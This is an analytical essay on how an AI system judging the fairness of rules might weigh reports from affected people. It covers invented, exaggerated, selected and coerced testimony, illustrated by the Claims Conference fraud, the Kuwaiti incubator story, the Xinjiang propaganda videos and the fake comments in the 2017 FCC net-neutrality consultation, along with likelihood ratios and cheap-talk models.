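# Manipulated and strategic testimony when AI weighs reports from affected people

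## What a report of harm can and cannot show

One ordinary way to find out whether a rule is morally acceptable is to reason from principles, such as that a penalty should fit the fault or that like cases should be treated alike. Another is to ask the people who live under the rule what it has done to them. An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges whether a rule, practice or act is morally acceptable and uses people's reports as part of its evidence. A report is a statement, offered as first-hand, of what a practice did to the speaker. An affected person is someone who bears the consequences of the practice.

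When an AI weighs reports from affected people, anyone who wants a particular verdict can try to get it by inventing a harm, exaggerating a real one, coaching or pressuring witnesses, or submitting reports in bulk. But if the AI responds by distrusting everyone, it will turn away people who really were harmed.

No government or company appears to have deployed an AI system whose sole task is moral evaluation. Researchers do test general-purpose language models on moral reasoning, but those tests mostly leave out the problem of testimony. In one case in *MoReBench* (2025), an AI tutor at a chess academy must decide whether to cut back its move suggestions after some families complain of unfair advantages. The complaints are given as part of the scenario, so the model does not have to judge whether the families are telling the truth. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) examines two steps of reasoning,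 from an abstract moral value to a specific precept and from the precept to a judgement on an action. Human annotators rate how convincing the steps are. The scenario, the action and a consequence are given in advance.

### Where AI already reads what the public writes

Governments already use AI to analyse the kind of text an evaluator would need. The UK's Consult tool sorts free-text answers to public consultations. According to *Consult*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, a language model (then GPT-4o) labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It draws up topics from batches of responses, merges duplicates, rewrites any topic that takes a stance in neutral wording, and assigns each response to the relevant topics. In a trial with 200 responses to each of three questions, the tool matched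 a senior policy adviser on about 85% of judgements about whether a response agreed with the proposal, and on 62% of themes. Two human labellers matched the same adviser on 70 to 73% of themes.

The government-built AI tool Consult had only a few test users in May 2025. By October it had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector (Horton, *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, 2025). The sorting took about two hours, and human experts then spent 22 hours checking it (Public Sector Executive, *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements*). The Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (December 2025) also looked for signs that the tool was less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics.

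The US Environmental Protection Agency tells commenters that it may use AI to pick out substantive comments, sort their arguments by theme and summarise them, while humans draft the replies. At a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the civil-rights lawyer Jonathan Walter warned that officials could just as easily tell a system to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He was reasoning from a case in which government staff had used ChatGPT to screen research grants, so his warning is not evidence that this has happened to public comments.

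Complaints and personal letters get similar treatment. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* describes how some UK councils use AI to summarise information and draft replies. The closest existing system to a moral evaluator is probably a tool at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. DWP's November 2025 record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, describes a system that scans about 25,000 letters and other documents a day and lists people who may need urgent help, under themes such as financial hardship or domestic abuse. Staff review the list, and the tool plays no part in decisions on entitlement.

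All of these tools classify what a text says. They don't assess whether it is true, much less whether the policy it complains about is wrong. The DWP scanner's model, for example, turns each theme into a sentence and estimates the probability that a letter entails that sentence. An invented letter about going hungry entails "the writer is in financial hardship" just as well as an honest one does. The accuracy figures for Consult and similar tools therefore apply to only one part of an evaluator's job, getting the content of the reports right.

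### Why principles need reports

Take an invented case. A benefits agency has a rule that stops a claimant's payment after one missed appointment. An AI evaluator looks at the rule and judges it fair. Its argument runs roughly like this: the agency tells claimants about the condition in advance, keeping an appointment is easy, anyone who misses one has chosen to, and the loss is short because the claimant can reapply. Then 400 reports of serious hardship arrive. Before reading them, the evaluator puts the probability that the rule causes serious hardship on a wide scale at 0.2. ("Wide scale" has to mean something definite if evidence is to bear on it. Say it means at least a tenth of the people whose payments the rule stops.)

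The evaluator's argument is well reasoned, but it rests on claims about the world that principles alone can't establish. Appointment letters might arrive after the appointment date, or reapplying might take six weeks when the rent is due in two. A claimant who reports such a problem has shown the evaluator a consequence that its premises left out and that it could not have discovered by thinking about fairness.

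The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends a broader version of this point in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014). She draws on the pragmatist idea that people can improve their moral principles by testing them in practice, through what she calls experiments in living. She argues that systematic moral bias is more likely to be corrected when all affected parties can help build and interpret these experiments. Her example is the abolition of slavery, after which Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each tried systems of free labour. Freed people's disputes over the terms of that labour shaped what their societies came to understand by freedom. *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, likens her method to scientific inquiry. Her evidence is historical and her argument philosophical, so her work doesn't measure how much participation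 helps. But it does suggest that affected people can correct how a society understands moral concepts such as freedom, as well as correcting the facts.

An evaluator could learn some of the consequences from administrative data without using testimony. The agency's records would show how many payments stopped and for how long. They would not show skipped meals or a loan from a violent former partner, because the agency had no reason to record such things. Someone has to report that these things happen before anyone can count them.

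### Four things a report may be offered to prove

Suppose one of the 400 claimants writes that her payment stopped in March after one missed appointment, that she lost her flat in April, and that the rule is cruel and does this to everyone. That letter could serve as evidence for four different claims:

1. **Event.** Her payment stopped, and she lost her flat because of it.
2. **Severity.** Losing the flat was very bad for her.
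3. **Prevalence.** Many of the people whose payments stop suffer something like this.
4. **Wrongness.** The rule is morally unacceptable.

Drug-safety officials have had to think hard about the first three because anyone can submit a report to their system. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of medical problems that follow vaccination in the United States. According to CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the number of reports alone is not evidence that a vaccine caused a problem, or evidence about the existence, severity, frequency or rate of problems. The system is still useful for picking up early hints of danger, which officials then test against other data less affected by the weaknesses of voluntary reporting.

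The event claim says that two things happened and that one caused the other. The VAERS guide explains why the causal part is hard to establish. Infants get most of their vaccinations at the age when they are at greatest risk of seizures and sudden death, so some will suffer these shortly after a vaccination by coincidence. Similarly, many benefit claimants are already close to eviction, and some would have lost their homes in April whatever happened in March. The guide also says that a report confirms that the event occurred at some time after the vaccination. Even that seems too strong, since CDC admits that reports can be unverifiable and sometimes appear fabricated. For the claimant's letter, the agency's payment log could confirm that the payment stopped, and a landlord's notice could confirm the eviction and perhaps the reason for it.

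The speaker knows better than anyone else how severe a loss was, at least in the sense of what it was like to live through. Severity is harder to compare between speakers, because one person may say "desperate" where another would say "difficult". An evaluator that has to rank harms will do better with details that mean the same thing from one speaker to the next, such as days without food or the size of a debt.

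The number of reports is most misleading as a measure of how common a harm is. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). But the bureau warns in its *Consumer Complaint Database* that the complaints it publishes are not a statistical sample and do not represent all consumers' experiences. It advises readers to consider a company's size when interpreting its complaint count. Similarly, CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that officials usually cannot use VAERS reports to calculate how often a problem occurs, because they do not know how many people had the vaccine.

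The 400 reports need a denominator in the same way. If the rule stopped 200,000 payments last year, each to a different person, then 400 is 0.2% of them. If it stopped 8,000, then 400 is 5%. Neither figure is the prevalence, because some people who suffer never write. VAERS receives reports of only a small fraction of actual events, and serious events are probably more likely to be reported than minor ones. If only one sufferer in ten wrote to the evaluator, and every letter were true, the prevalence would be 2% in the first case, well under the 10% threshold, and 50% in the second, far over it. The evaluator would learn more about prevalence from a random sample of the people whose payments stopped than from another thousand volunteers.

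Suppose the evaluator has established that half of the people whose payments stop fall into serious hardship, and that the rule is the cause. These facts alone don't show that the rule is wrong. A defender can accept them and reply that the rule keeps appointments running for everybody else, or that the agency owes nothing to people who break a condition they accepted. To conclude that the rule is wrong, the evaluator also needs a moral premise, such as that a public body may not impose a loss this large for a fault this small. That premise may be obviously right, but it does not come from the letters.

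The evaluator's premise also determines which facts matter. An evaluator that adds up benefits and harms across the population badly needs to know how common the harm is. One that asks whether any single person could reasonably reject the rule may hardly need to know this, since one well-supported case of someone ruined by a late letter could be enough to reject it.

Without any new moral premise, reports can still refute a factual premise in the argument for the opposite verdict. If keeping the appointment was not easy, the evaluator's original argument that the rule is fair fails. That leaves the rule undefended but does not show that it is unfair.

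### Strategic testimony

Strategic testimony is a report whose content, timing or existence somebody has chosen for its effect on the verdict. Such a report can be true. Suppose a claimants' group has 60 members whose payments stopped, of whom ten were ruined and fifty got by. The group sends in only the ten stories, accurate in every detail, on the day before the evaluator reports. An evaluator that took the ten as typical would badly overestimate how common ruin was, and the group chose them for that reason. The agency could mislead the evaluator in the opposite direction by inviting letters only from claimants who say the rule got them back on their feet.

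Honest error is different because the speaker is trying to be accurate. A claimant may sincerely blame the missed-appointment rule when his payment stopped because of a change of address. Lying is different again, because a liar asserts what he believes to be false, and he may do so without thinking about the verdict. A man who missed his appointment because he was drunk might, out of shame, write that he was in hospital. The CDC's rules treat error and deceit separately. The agency expects some reports to be incomplete or inaccurate, but officials may review a report before it enters the database if it looks fabricated with intent to mislead, and knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime. The group's ten true stories would fit neither category.

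Advocacy is the hardest to separate from strategic testimony. Nearly everyone who writes to a public body hopes to change something, and that is legitimate. EPA asks commenters to explain how a proposal will affect them and to argue for what they want. A stake in the outcome therefore doesn't make a report strategic. If it did, evaluators would be quickest to distrust the people with the most to tell. A better test is whether the evaluator would still have received an accurate report if the facts had favoured the other side. A claimant who would have described her month accurately whether it went well or badly is a witness with a stake. If she would have kept quiet about a good month, or an organiser would have dropped her letter, the evaluator is seeing a selected report and should allow for that even if every word is true. A single letter seldom shows which of these is the case.

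### How far one report should move the evaluator

The likelihood ratio gives a way to say how much selection matters. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Take the claim that the rule causes serious hardship on a wide scale, with its prior of 0.2. Suppose the evaluator thinks that a letter describing serious hardship would arrive in a given week with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A letter arrives. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and the update goes through the odds:

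- prior odds: 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25
- new odds: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75
- new probability: 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 0.43

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a campaign group is active and would get such a letter sent this week however common the hardship is. The letter's probability becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio drops to 1.33 and the new probability is 0.25, hardly above where the evaluator began. The letter may still be true, since a group of any size can usually find one person whom the rule has ruined. It remains good evidence about the writer's own case, but it is now poor evidence about how the rule affects everyone else.

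(The numbers are invented, and estimating real ones is most of the work. Nor can the evaluator multiply by 3 four hundred times, because that is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that, given the facts, one report's appearance does not make another more or less probable.)

However it sets these numbers, an evaluator can credit a false report or discount a true one. A second DWP tool makes similar errors, though about urgency rather than truth. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, an October 2025 record, describes a model that flags signs of possible harm in about 2 million claimant messages a month. In 2024 its recall was 79.7%, so it missed about one urgent message in five. Its precision was 15.3%, so about 85 of every 100 flags were mistaken.

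A flag from this model is strong evidence that a message is urgent. In the data that DWP used to build the model, about one message in a hundred was urgent. If the same rate held in use, the precision and recall together imply a likelihood ratio of about 18, meaning that an urgent message was about 18 times as likely to be flagged as a non-urgent one. Most flags were still wrong because urgent messages were so rare. An evaluator that judged each report of hardship by its strength alone, ignoring how common that hardship was, would likewise accept too many false reports when the hardship was rare.

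DWP can tolerate 85 mistaken flags because each takes a caseworker only a little time, and staff read the unflagged messages anyway. A moral evaluator may have no such second check. It may condemn a fair rule if it believes false reports, and other claimants may be worse off under whatever replaces that rule. If it discounts true reports, payments will continue to be stopped, and the people who wrote will have nowhere obvious to turn next. Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when the disbelief comes from prejudice about the speaker. With a stricter standard of proof, the evaluator will believe fewer false reports but discount more true ones, unless it also finds better evidence.

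## Invented, exaggerated, coached and coerced testimony

To reject false reports without rejecting true ones, an evaluator has to know how reports can be false or misleading. The harm may never have happened, or the speaker may not be who she appears to be. A real harm may have been smaller than she claims or had another cause. Even if every speaker is accurate, someone else may have chosen which of them the evaluator hears in a way that misleads. A speaker may also not have been free to say anything else.

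People can use any of these to attack a practice or to defend it. For the rule that stops a benefit payment after one missed appointment, the possibilities look something like this:

| What is false | To condemn the rule | To defend the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The event | A claimant invents an eviction | A claimant invents a job he found because his payment stopped |
| The speaker | A campaigner poses as a claimant | An agency employee poses as a grateful claimant |
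| The degree | Two missed meals become a week without food | A six-week wait becomes "a few days" |
| The selection | A group forwards only stories of ruin | The agency forwards only thank-you letters |
| The freedom to speak | An organiser threatens to expel members who say they coped | A caseworker hints that the next payment depends on a kind word |

Coaching has no row of its own because it can produce any of these falsehoods or none. An adviser who helps a claimant put her dates in order is coaching her, and probably makes her letter better evidence. If the adviser supplies the dates himself, he is helping her invent an event.

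### Invented histories: the Claims Conference fraud

The Conference on Jewish Material Claims Against Germany (the Claims Conference) runs compensation funds for victims of Nazi persecution. For over a decade, a network of recruiters, applicants and corrupt employees stole from two of those funds. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes how they did it in *Former Holocaust Claims Conference Director Sentenced To Eight Years In Prison*.

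The Hardship Fund made one-time payments of about $3,500 to people who had fled their cities and become refugees. Recruiters collected passports and birth certificates from people who did not qualify, many of whom were born after the war. The conspirators altered the papers and passed them to insiders, who processed the claims. Each applicant kept part of the cheque and gave the rest to the conspirators. The Claims Conference found at least 3,839 applications that appeared fraudulent, with a loss of about $12.3 million.

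The Article 2 Fund paid about $400 a month and required applicants to have spent 18 months in a ghetto, 18 months in hiding or under a false identity, or six months in a concentration or labour camp. A false birth date alone did not meet these requirements, so the conspirators also supplied persecution histories, and some of the detailed ones were completely invented. At least 1,112 fraudulent cases cost the fund about $45 million, or roughly $40,000 each, equal to about eight years of monthly payments.

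The Claims Conference obtained documents from outside sources to verify that applicants had suffered persecution, but the conspirators altered those documents as well. They could do this because they had people inside the office, including Semen Domnitser, who directed both funds from 1999 until 2010.

Investigators had trouble counting the false claims even though they had the files. At the time of the first arrests, the news agency JTA reported 4,957 false one-time payments and 658 false pension claims. By Domnitser's sentencing in 2013, the count of false one-time payments had fallen by more than a thousand and the count of false pension claims had risen by about 70%. Calculating a rate of fraud would also require the number of honest applications.

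These people wanted money, and nobody's opinion of Nazi persecution depended on their stories, so the case provides little evidence about how often people invent harms to influence a moral verdict. But it does show how a known threshold helps people lie. If 18 months in a ghetto qualifies and 17 months does not, a forger knows exactly what to write. Similarly, if an evaluator announced that it would count only hardship lasting more than a month, it could expect many people to claim five weeks.

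### A concealed speaker and a growing number: Kuwait, 1990

In October 1990, ten weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl identified only as Nayirah testified before the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, a group of members of the US Congress. She said she had volunteered at al-Addan hospital and had seen Iraqi soldiers take 15 babies out of their incubators and leave them on the cold floor to die.

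Nayirah's father was Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. *Kuwait's Stolen Incubators* (1992), an investigation of the story by the human rights group Middle East Watch, also reports that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing for Citizens for a Free Kuwait, a lobby group that drew about 95% of its funds from the Kuwaiti government. According to a trade newsletter that Rampton quotes on the website PR Watch, a member of the firm's staff had given Nayirah media coaching.

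None of that proves her story false. A girl with relatives under occupation has an obvious reason to withhold her surname. But the caucus needed to know how close she was to a government that wanted American military help, and the organisers could have disclosed that without naming her. An evaluator can let speakers stay anonymous and still ask about their ties to the parties.

Once Iraqi forces had left, investigators could check whether the event itself had happened. Middle East Watch visited al-Addan hospital three times in March 1991 and found about 25 incubators, which staff said was the same number as before the invasion. The hospital's director, who had been on duty from the invasion until December, said that nobody had thrown any baby out of an incubator, and the maternity doctors agreed. These witnesses loathed the occupation. Kuwaiti health workers had secretly photographed victims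 of torture and execution, and they gave the pictures to the investigators. People with good reason to accuse Iraq would be unlikely to deny a true accusation, so their denials are strong evidence that the event did not happen.

Hill & Knowlton disputed this, maintaining that Nayirah had worked at the hospital under an assumed name, though nobody had publicly produced proof. In February 1992 the US embassy in Kuwait relayed an account from al-Addan in which four babies died after soldiers demanded the equipment. In that account, the soldiers locked the incubators in another room and later brought them out for a news crew to film. Middle East Watch pointed out that this contradicted Nayirah's testimony, and that no defender of the story had named a dead infant or bereaved parent. It concluded that the allegation had no basis.

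Other witnesses described mass burials, and their numbers can be checked against cemetery records. On 24 August 1990 workers at al-Rigga cemetery buried thirty infants, by far the most in one day. Nineteen had died before the invasion. The other eleven had died at different hospitals over three weeks, and nothing in the records linked any of the deaths to stolen incubators. Ali al-Huwail, a doctor, spoke of 60 to 70 incubator deaths in November and 92 in January. Ibrahim Bahbahani, an orthodontist who presented himself to the UN Security Council as a surgeon, testified to 120 burials. He later told ABC News that he had buried about thirty babies himself and did not know where they had come from. Amnesty International quoted an anonymous source for a figure of 312 deaths. When Middle East Watch found the source, he denied having given that number. Kuwait had only about 200 incubators, and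 at the largest maternity hospital perhaps a fifth were in use.

Some of this testimony may have been sincere. Iraqi troops were looting hospitals, and the doctors had buried the bodies without examining them, so they could have believed what they heard about the cause of death. Middle East Watch acknowledged this possibility but could not explain how thirty burials had turned into reports of so many more.

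The selection of witnesses was also misleading. During the occupation, a number of Kuwaiti health professionals told Middle East Watch that groups affiliated with the government had told them not to speak out unless they would endorse the incubator story. Listeners in Washington would have heard several doctors agree and might have taken this as confirmation, without knowing that doctors who disagreed had been told to keep quiet.

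President Bush repeated the incubator story in the months before the war, and several senators cited it when they voted to authorise force. Iraq did carry out hundreds of extrajudicial killings and more than ten thousand detentions in Kuwait, so an evaluator could have condemned the occupation without that story. The false reports still did harm because they drew attention away from these abuses, and exposed fabrications can make people slower to believe later true reports.

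### Coerced contentment in Xinjiang

Early in 2021, thousands of short videos appeared in which people from Xinjiang said how free and happy they were. Xinjiang is the western Chinese region where the state has sent hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Muslims to indoctrination camps. In the videos, a shop owner, a taxi driver and a retiree in her eighties expressed anger at Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state, who had accused China of genocide. Most of the videos carried no official logo.

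ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and the *New York Times* analysed more than 3,000 of the clips. Hundreds contained near-identical phrases. In over 1,000, the speakers said they had recently come across Pompeo's remarks, and more than 600 used some variation of "complete nonsense". The clips tended to appear first on an app owned by the regional arm of the Communist Party's newspaper, then on YouTube and Twitter with English subtitles. A used-car dealer who had appeared in one told a reporter by phone that local propaganda authorities had produced it, and gave the reporter an official's number.

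GIJN's *Investigating the Rising Threat of “Selfie” Propaganda Campaigns* explains that the reporters first looked for hired actors but found ordinary people, each enlisted to make a separate scripted video. An identity check would therefore have passed nearly everyone, including the hairdressers, who really did that job.

A shared script shows that somebody coordinated the speakers, but not that they would have suffered for refusing, since a trade union might also send its members a script that they gladly read out. The evidence for coercion comes mostly from people who know the speakers and from the fact that the same authorities ran both the camps and the campaign. Rebiya Kadeer, a Uyghur activist in exile, recognised two granddaughters in one of the videos. She told the reporters that her relatives knew they were not telling the truth but had to say what the government wanted. The Uyghur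 Human Rights Project's *The Happiest Muslims in the World* calls videos like these "hostage propaganda". Neither source is neutral, since the Project is an advocacy group and Kadeer opposes the Chinese government, but their reading fits the rest of the evidence much better than the idea that thousands of people spontaneously chose the same words.

If coercion makes anyone an official visits say "we are very free" whether or not it is true, a video of them saying it is equally probable either way. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so even three thousand such videos would not change an evaluator's odds that the speakers are free. The videos can still be evidence of other things. Kadeer, who had last seen her granddaughters as infants, learned from the clip what had become of them.

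Whoever runs a practice often has power over the people it affects. A benefits agency can stop a claimant's money, while a claimants' group can do little worse than expel her. So evaluators should suspect coercion most when reports favour the party that the speakers depend on. That party may not need to fake contentment, because if it can frighten people out of complaining, there will be no suspicious text to analyse. An evaluator that checked claims of harm for manipulation but took claims of satisfaction at face value would favour whoever could best silence complaints.

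### Paid, composite and mistaken witnesses

Real cases don't always fit into one row of the table. Suppose a campaign group pays a claimant £200 to tell the evaluator how she lost her flat, and everything she says is true. The event, the speaker and the degree are not false, but the selection may be, depending on the terms of the payment. If the group would have paid her the same for saying that she had managed fine, the money hardly matters. If it pays only for accounts of hardship, the evaluator is seeing a selected report, and the claimant also has a reason to exaggerate. Payment alone proves little, since a genuine survivor who applied to the Article 2 Fund wanted the same $400 a month as the fraudsters did.

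Suppose a charity worker has met three claimants. One lost her flat, one ended up in hospital and one lost custody of a child. To protect their privacy, the worker writes a single first-person letter in which one woman suffers all three. Every event in the letter happened, but no real person suffered all of them. An evaluator that adds up harms across the population may be misled only slightly if it counts the letter as three moderate cases, but one that checks whether the rule is unbearable for any single person would be badly misled, because the woman in the letter is worse off than any real claimant. If the worker labels the letter as a composite, it becomes an illustration rather than a report.

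A mistaken memory and a lie can produce the same text, but they have different causes. A man writes in a letter that he went nine days without food money because he remembers it that way, but his bank statement shows four. The number is wrong, but nobody chose it for its effect, so the testimony is not strategic. If an organiser has seen the bank statement and submits the letter anyway, the testimony becomes strategic even though the man is sincere, and an evaluator that looked for signs of dishonesty in him would find none. The bank statement would expose the error in both cases. A penalty for lying would not correct the man's memory, though it might deter the organiser.

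ChinaFile's *In What Purport to be Lifestyle Videos, Uyghur Influencers Promote Beijing’s Narrative* examined seven vloggers who film their daily lives in Xinjiang and at times repeat official statements word for word. Such a vlogger might believe the official line, repeat it to stay out of trouble, or be following an instruction, and it is hard to tell which because the words would be the same in each case.

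### Exaggeration as a game

People can exaggerate their losses without forging documents or recruiting accomplices, so an evaluator should expect many exaggerated claims. Discounting every claim to correct for this penalises people who report accurately. If most claimants double their losses and the evaluator halves every claim, someone who lost £400 and claims £800 is credited with the correct £400, but someone who lost £400 and claims £400 is credited with only £200.

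A more careful evaluator would work out what each figure probably means. Say that half of all claimants lost £400 and half lost £800, and that in both groups 80% double and 20% are exact. A letter claiming £1,600 must come from a doubler who lost £800, and a letter claiming £400 must come from an exact reporter, so the evaluator can credit both correctly. A claim of £800 is ambiguous:

- doublers who lost £400: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of all claimants
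- exact reporters who lost £800: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all claimants
- average true loss behind the claim: (0.4 × £400 + 0.1 × £800) / 0.5 = £480

So £480 is the best estimate for anyone who writes £800. The doublers gain £80 each by exaggerating, and the exact reporters lose £320 each because others exaggerate. An exact reporter who has noticed this may well write £1,600 next time.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this kind of escalation can settle. They model an informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call it cheap talk when, as here, messages cost nothing and the receiver cannot check them. Their main result is that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges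 the truth lies in. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired. The theorem itself was correct.)

In a standard special case, true losses are equally likely to lie anywhere from £0 to £1,000. The evaluator wants to credit each claimant with her true loss, while each claimant wants credit for £100 more than she lost. Both judge an outcome by the square of the distance between the credit given and the credit they want. The evaluator can't rely on exact figures, because if it believed them, everyone would add £100. If it subtracted £100 to compensate, everyone would add £200, and so on.

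Claimants can still use two vague words truthfully. Let "small" mean a loss below £300 and "large" a loss from £300 to £1,000. The evaluator's best guess is the middle of each range, so it credits £150 for "small" and £650 for "large". A claimant who lost £280 would like credit for £380. That is £230 from the credit for "small" and £270 from the credit for "large", so she truthfully says "small". A claimant who lost £320 wants £420, which is closer to £650, so she truthfully says "large". A claimant who lost exactly £300 wants £400, which is £250 from both credits, so the boundary has to be there. The credits are so far apart that a claimant can't exaggerate slightly, and a big exaggeration would overshoot what she wants.

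The same balancing condition applies at every boundary when there are more categories. If each claimant wants credit for b more than her loss, each category must be 4b wider than the one below it. Fitting N categories into the scale therefore requires 2N(N − 1)b to be less than the whole range:

- With b = £100, two categories need £400 and three would need £1,200, so the limit is two.
- With b = £20, five categories fit, with boundaries at £40, £160, £360 and £640.
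- With b = £250 or more, only one category is left. Every claimant gets £500 and the letters tell the evaluator nothing.

Crawford and Sobel prove a general version of this pattern. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided both sides settle on the equilibrium with the most categories.

In this special case the categories get wider toward the top, so an evaluator can learn more about small losses than large ones. With b = £100, a claimant who lost £310 and one who lost everything, £1,000, both get credit for £650. The second claimant is under-credited by £350 even though she told the truth, because other claimants' incentive to exaggerate leaves her no credible way to report her loss more precisely.

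Testimony is even less informative when the speaker cares only about the verdict. Suppose a campaigner wants the evaluator to condemn the rule whatever the facts are. He would always use the wording most likely to get it condemned, so his choice of words would carry no information about the facts. The same is true of an official who always wants an acquittal.

The model is bleak partly because it assumes that every claimant exaggerates when it helps them, all by the same known amount, and that nobody can check anything. In practice, many people dislike lying, and some claims leave records. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so speakers can withhold it but cannot lie. A claimant with a dated eviction notice is closer to that second situation, and her notice can distinguish her from people who merely say "large". This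 works only while forgery is difficult, as the altered papers at the Claims Conference showed.

### What research on victimhood signalling supports

A fair number of people admit to having feigned harm. In *Signaling Virtuous Victimhood as Indicators of Dark Triad Personalities*, Ok, Qian and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they had ever pretended to be hurt or harmed to improve their chances of getting something they wanted. Among 300 American adults from an online work platform, 34% said yes, as did 24% of a nationally representative sample of 1,509 Canadians. But the question covers a whole lifetime and any stakes, so someone who once faked a stomach ache as a child to stay home from school would count. Neither figure should be read as the share of hardship letters that are false.

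Ok and colleagues then tested whether people who present themselves as both victims and good people receive more help. In one study, 235 people read about David, a man paralysed by a stranger's bullet. Depending on the version, he had been volunteering at a charity softball game, walking past a grocery store, or visiting a strip club. Readers rated their likelihood of donating at 6.48, 5.84 and 3.91 respectively on a nine-point scale. The version they read accounted for about 17% of the variation in their answers, mostly because of the lower ratings for the strip club version. The difference between the charity game and grocery store versions was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and readers said they would give about $24 in the first case and $23 in the second.

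In a second study, 377 people read a crowdfunding appeal from Jessie, who needed $6,000 to finish a hairdressing course. When the appeal mentioned neither hardship nor volunteering, willingness to help averaged 2.45 out of 7. Mentioning her volunteering raised it to 3.65, describing her addicted mother, abusive partner and mental health problems raised it to 3.97, and including both raised it to 4.39. Among readers told about the hardship, the volunteering made no statistically significant difference. In a third study, 236 people thought of somebody they knew who claimed to have had a hard life. Their willingness to help averaged 7.39 out of 9 for a moral person, 3.88 for an immoral one, and 6.53 when the instructions didn't mention morality.

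These studies all measured stated intentions about imagined requests, mostly from strangers, and no money changed hands. They didn't test whether people believe false claims, but they do suggest a way to manipulate an audience without lying. David's injury was the same in every version, and readers rated it as about equally severe. An organiser who wanted donations, or a verdict, could pick the claimants who volunteer at weekends and leave out the ones who drink, even though claimants' good works are irrelevant to judging what a rule does to people.

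The findings on personality are the easiest part of this research to misuse. Ok and colleagues built a ten-item scale of how often people tell others about their disadvantages, and combined it with a measure of how often they display their virtue. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy (the Dark Triad) sent both signals more often, even after controlling for characteristics such as ethnicity, gender and disability. Frequent signallers were also more likely to lie for a bonus and to exaggerate harm in a workplace scenario. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to virtuous victim signaling and exploitation of accusations* describes a later study by other researchers, which found that the links with narcissism and Machiavellianism persisted after controlling for indicators of actual victimhood.

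But the scale measures how often people speak, and the researchers did not check whether what they said was true. For one item, respondents report how often they have disclosed a struggle with mental health issues, so someone with depression who is open about it will score higher than someone who has never been ill.

Even if the correlation is entirely real, it doesn't mean that someone who reports a harm is likely to have strongly Machiavellian traits. Suppose one person in twenty has such traits, and that these people are twice as likely as others to report a harm. Among those who report one, the share with these traits is (0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1), or about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, but the traits would have to be common, or their effect on reporting very large, for most complainants to have them. Ok and colleagues say they do not think most victim signals are inaccurate.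 In PsyPost's *New study suggests people with dark personalities weaponize victimhood to gain advantage* (2021), they "strongly caution against" concluding that everyone who sends these signals has such traits.

People seem inclined to think worse of those who complain publicly. *The reputational consequences of victim signaling* (Aquino, Thau and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 1,430 participants in total, some using pairs of co-workers and some using written scenarios. Observers judged people who spoke publicly about their suffering more harshly than people in similar circumstances who kept quiet, and attributed more Dark Triad traits to them. In two of the studies, liberals were less inclined than conservatives to draw some of these inferences about speakers from minority groups. An evaluator that treated complaining as a sign of bad character would repeat this judgement, most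 often against people with real grievances.

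## Reports produced in bulk, from the 2017 net-neutrality comments to language models

The manipulations described so far needed a real person for almost every false report. The Claims Conference fraud required recruiters, forged papers and applicants who wanted a share of the money, and the authorities in Xinjiang had to film thousands of people one at a time. An organiser who can produce reports without finding people to make them has much lower costs. The best-documented case is from a US public consultation in 2017, before language models could write convincing letters.

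### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadband companies, proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality. Those rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them more for faster delivery. Anyone could comment through the FCC's website, and more than 22 million comments arrived. In May 2021 the New York attorney general, Letitia James, published an investigation which found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, the fakes came from three sources:

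| Source | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign funded by the broadband industry | over 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | over 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unidentified | over 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its share, or about 49 cents per comment. In internal documents, the group described its aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. This was astroturfing, an organised campaign presented as the spontaneous action of many separate people.

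The Californian was a college student who combined a website that generates fake names with a disposable email service, according to TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021). Security researchers call this a sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many people in a system that gives weight to each identity. He didn't disguise it well. An FCC spokesman quoted in Futurism's *FCC Says 7.5 Million Pro-Net Neutrality Comments Were Faked* described more than 7.5 million copies of one short letter, sent from about 45,000 addresses (roughly 167 copies per address) that a single fake-email site had generated.

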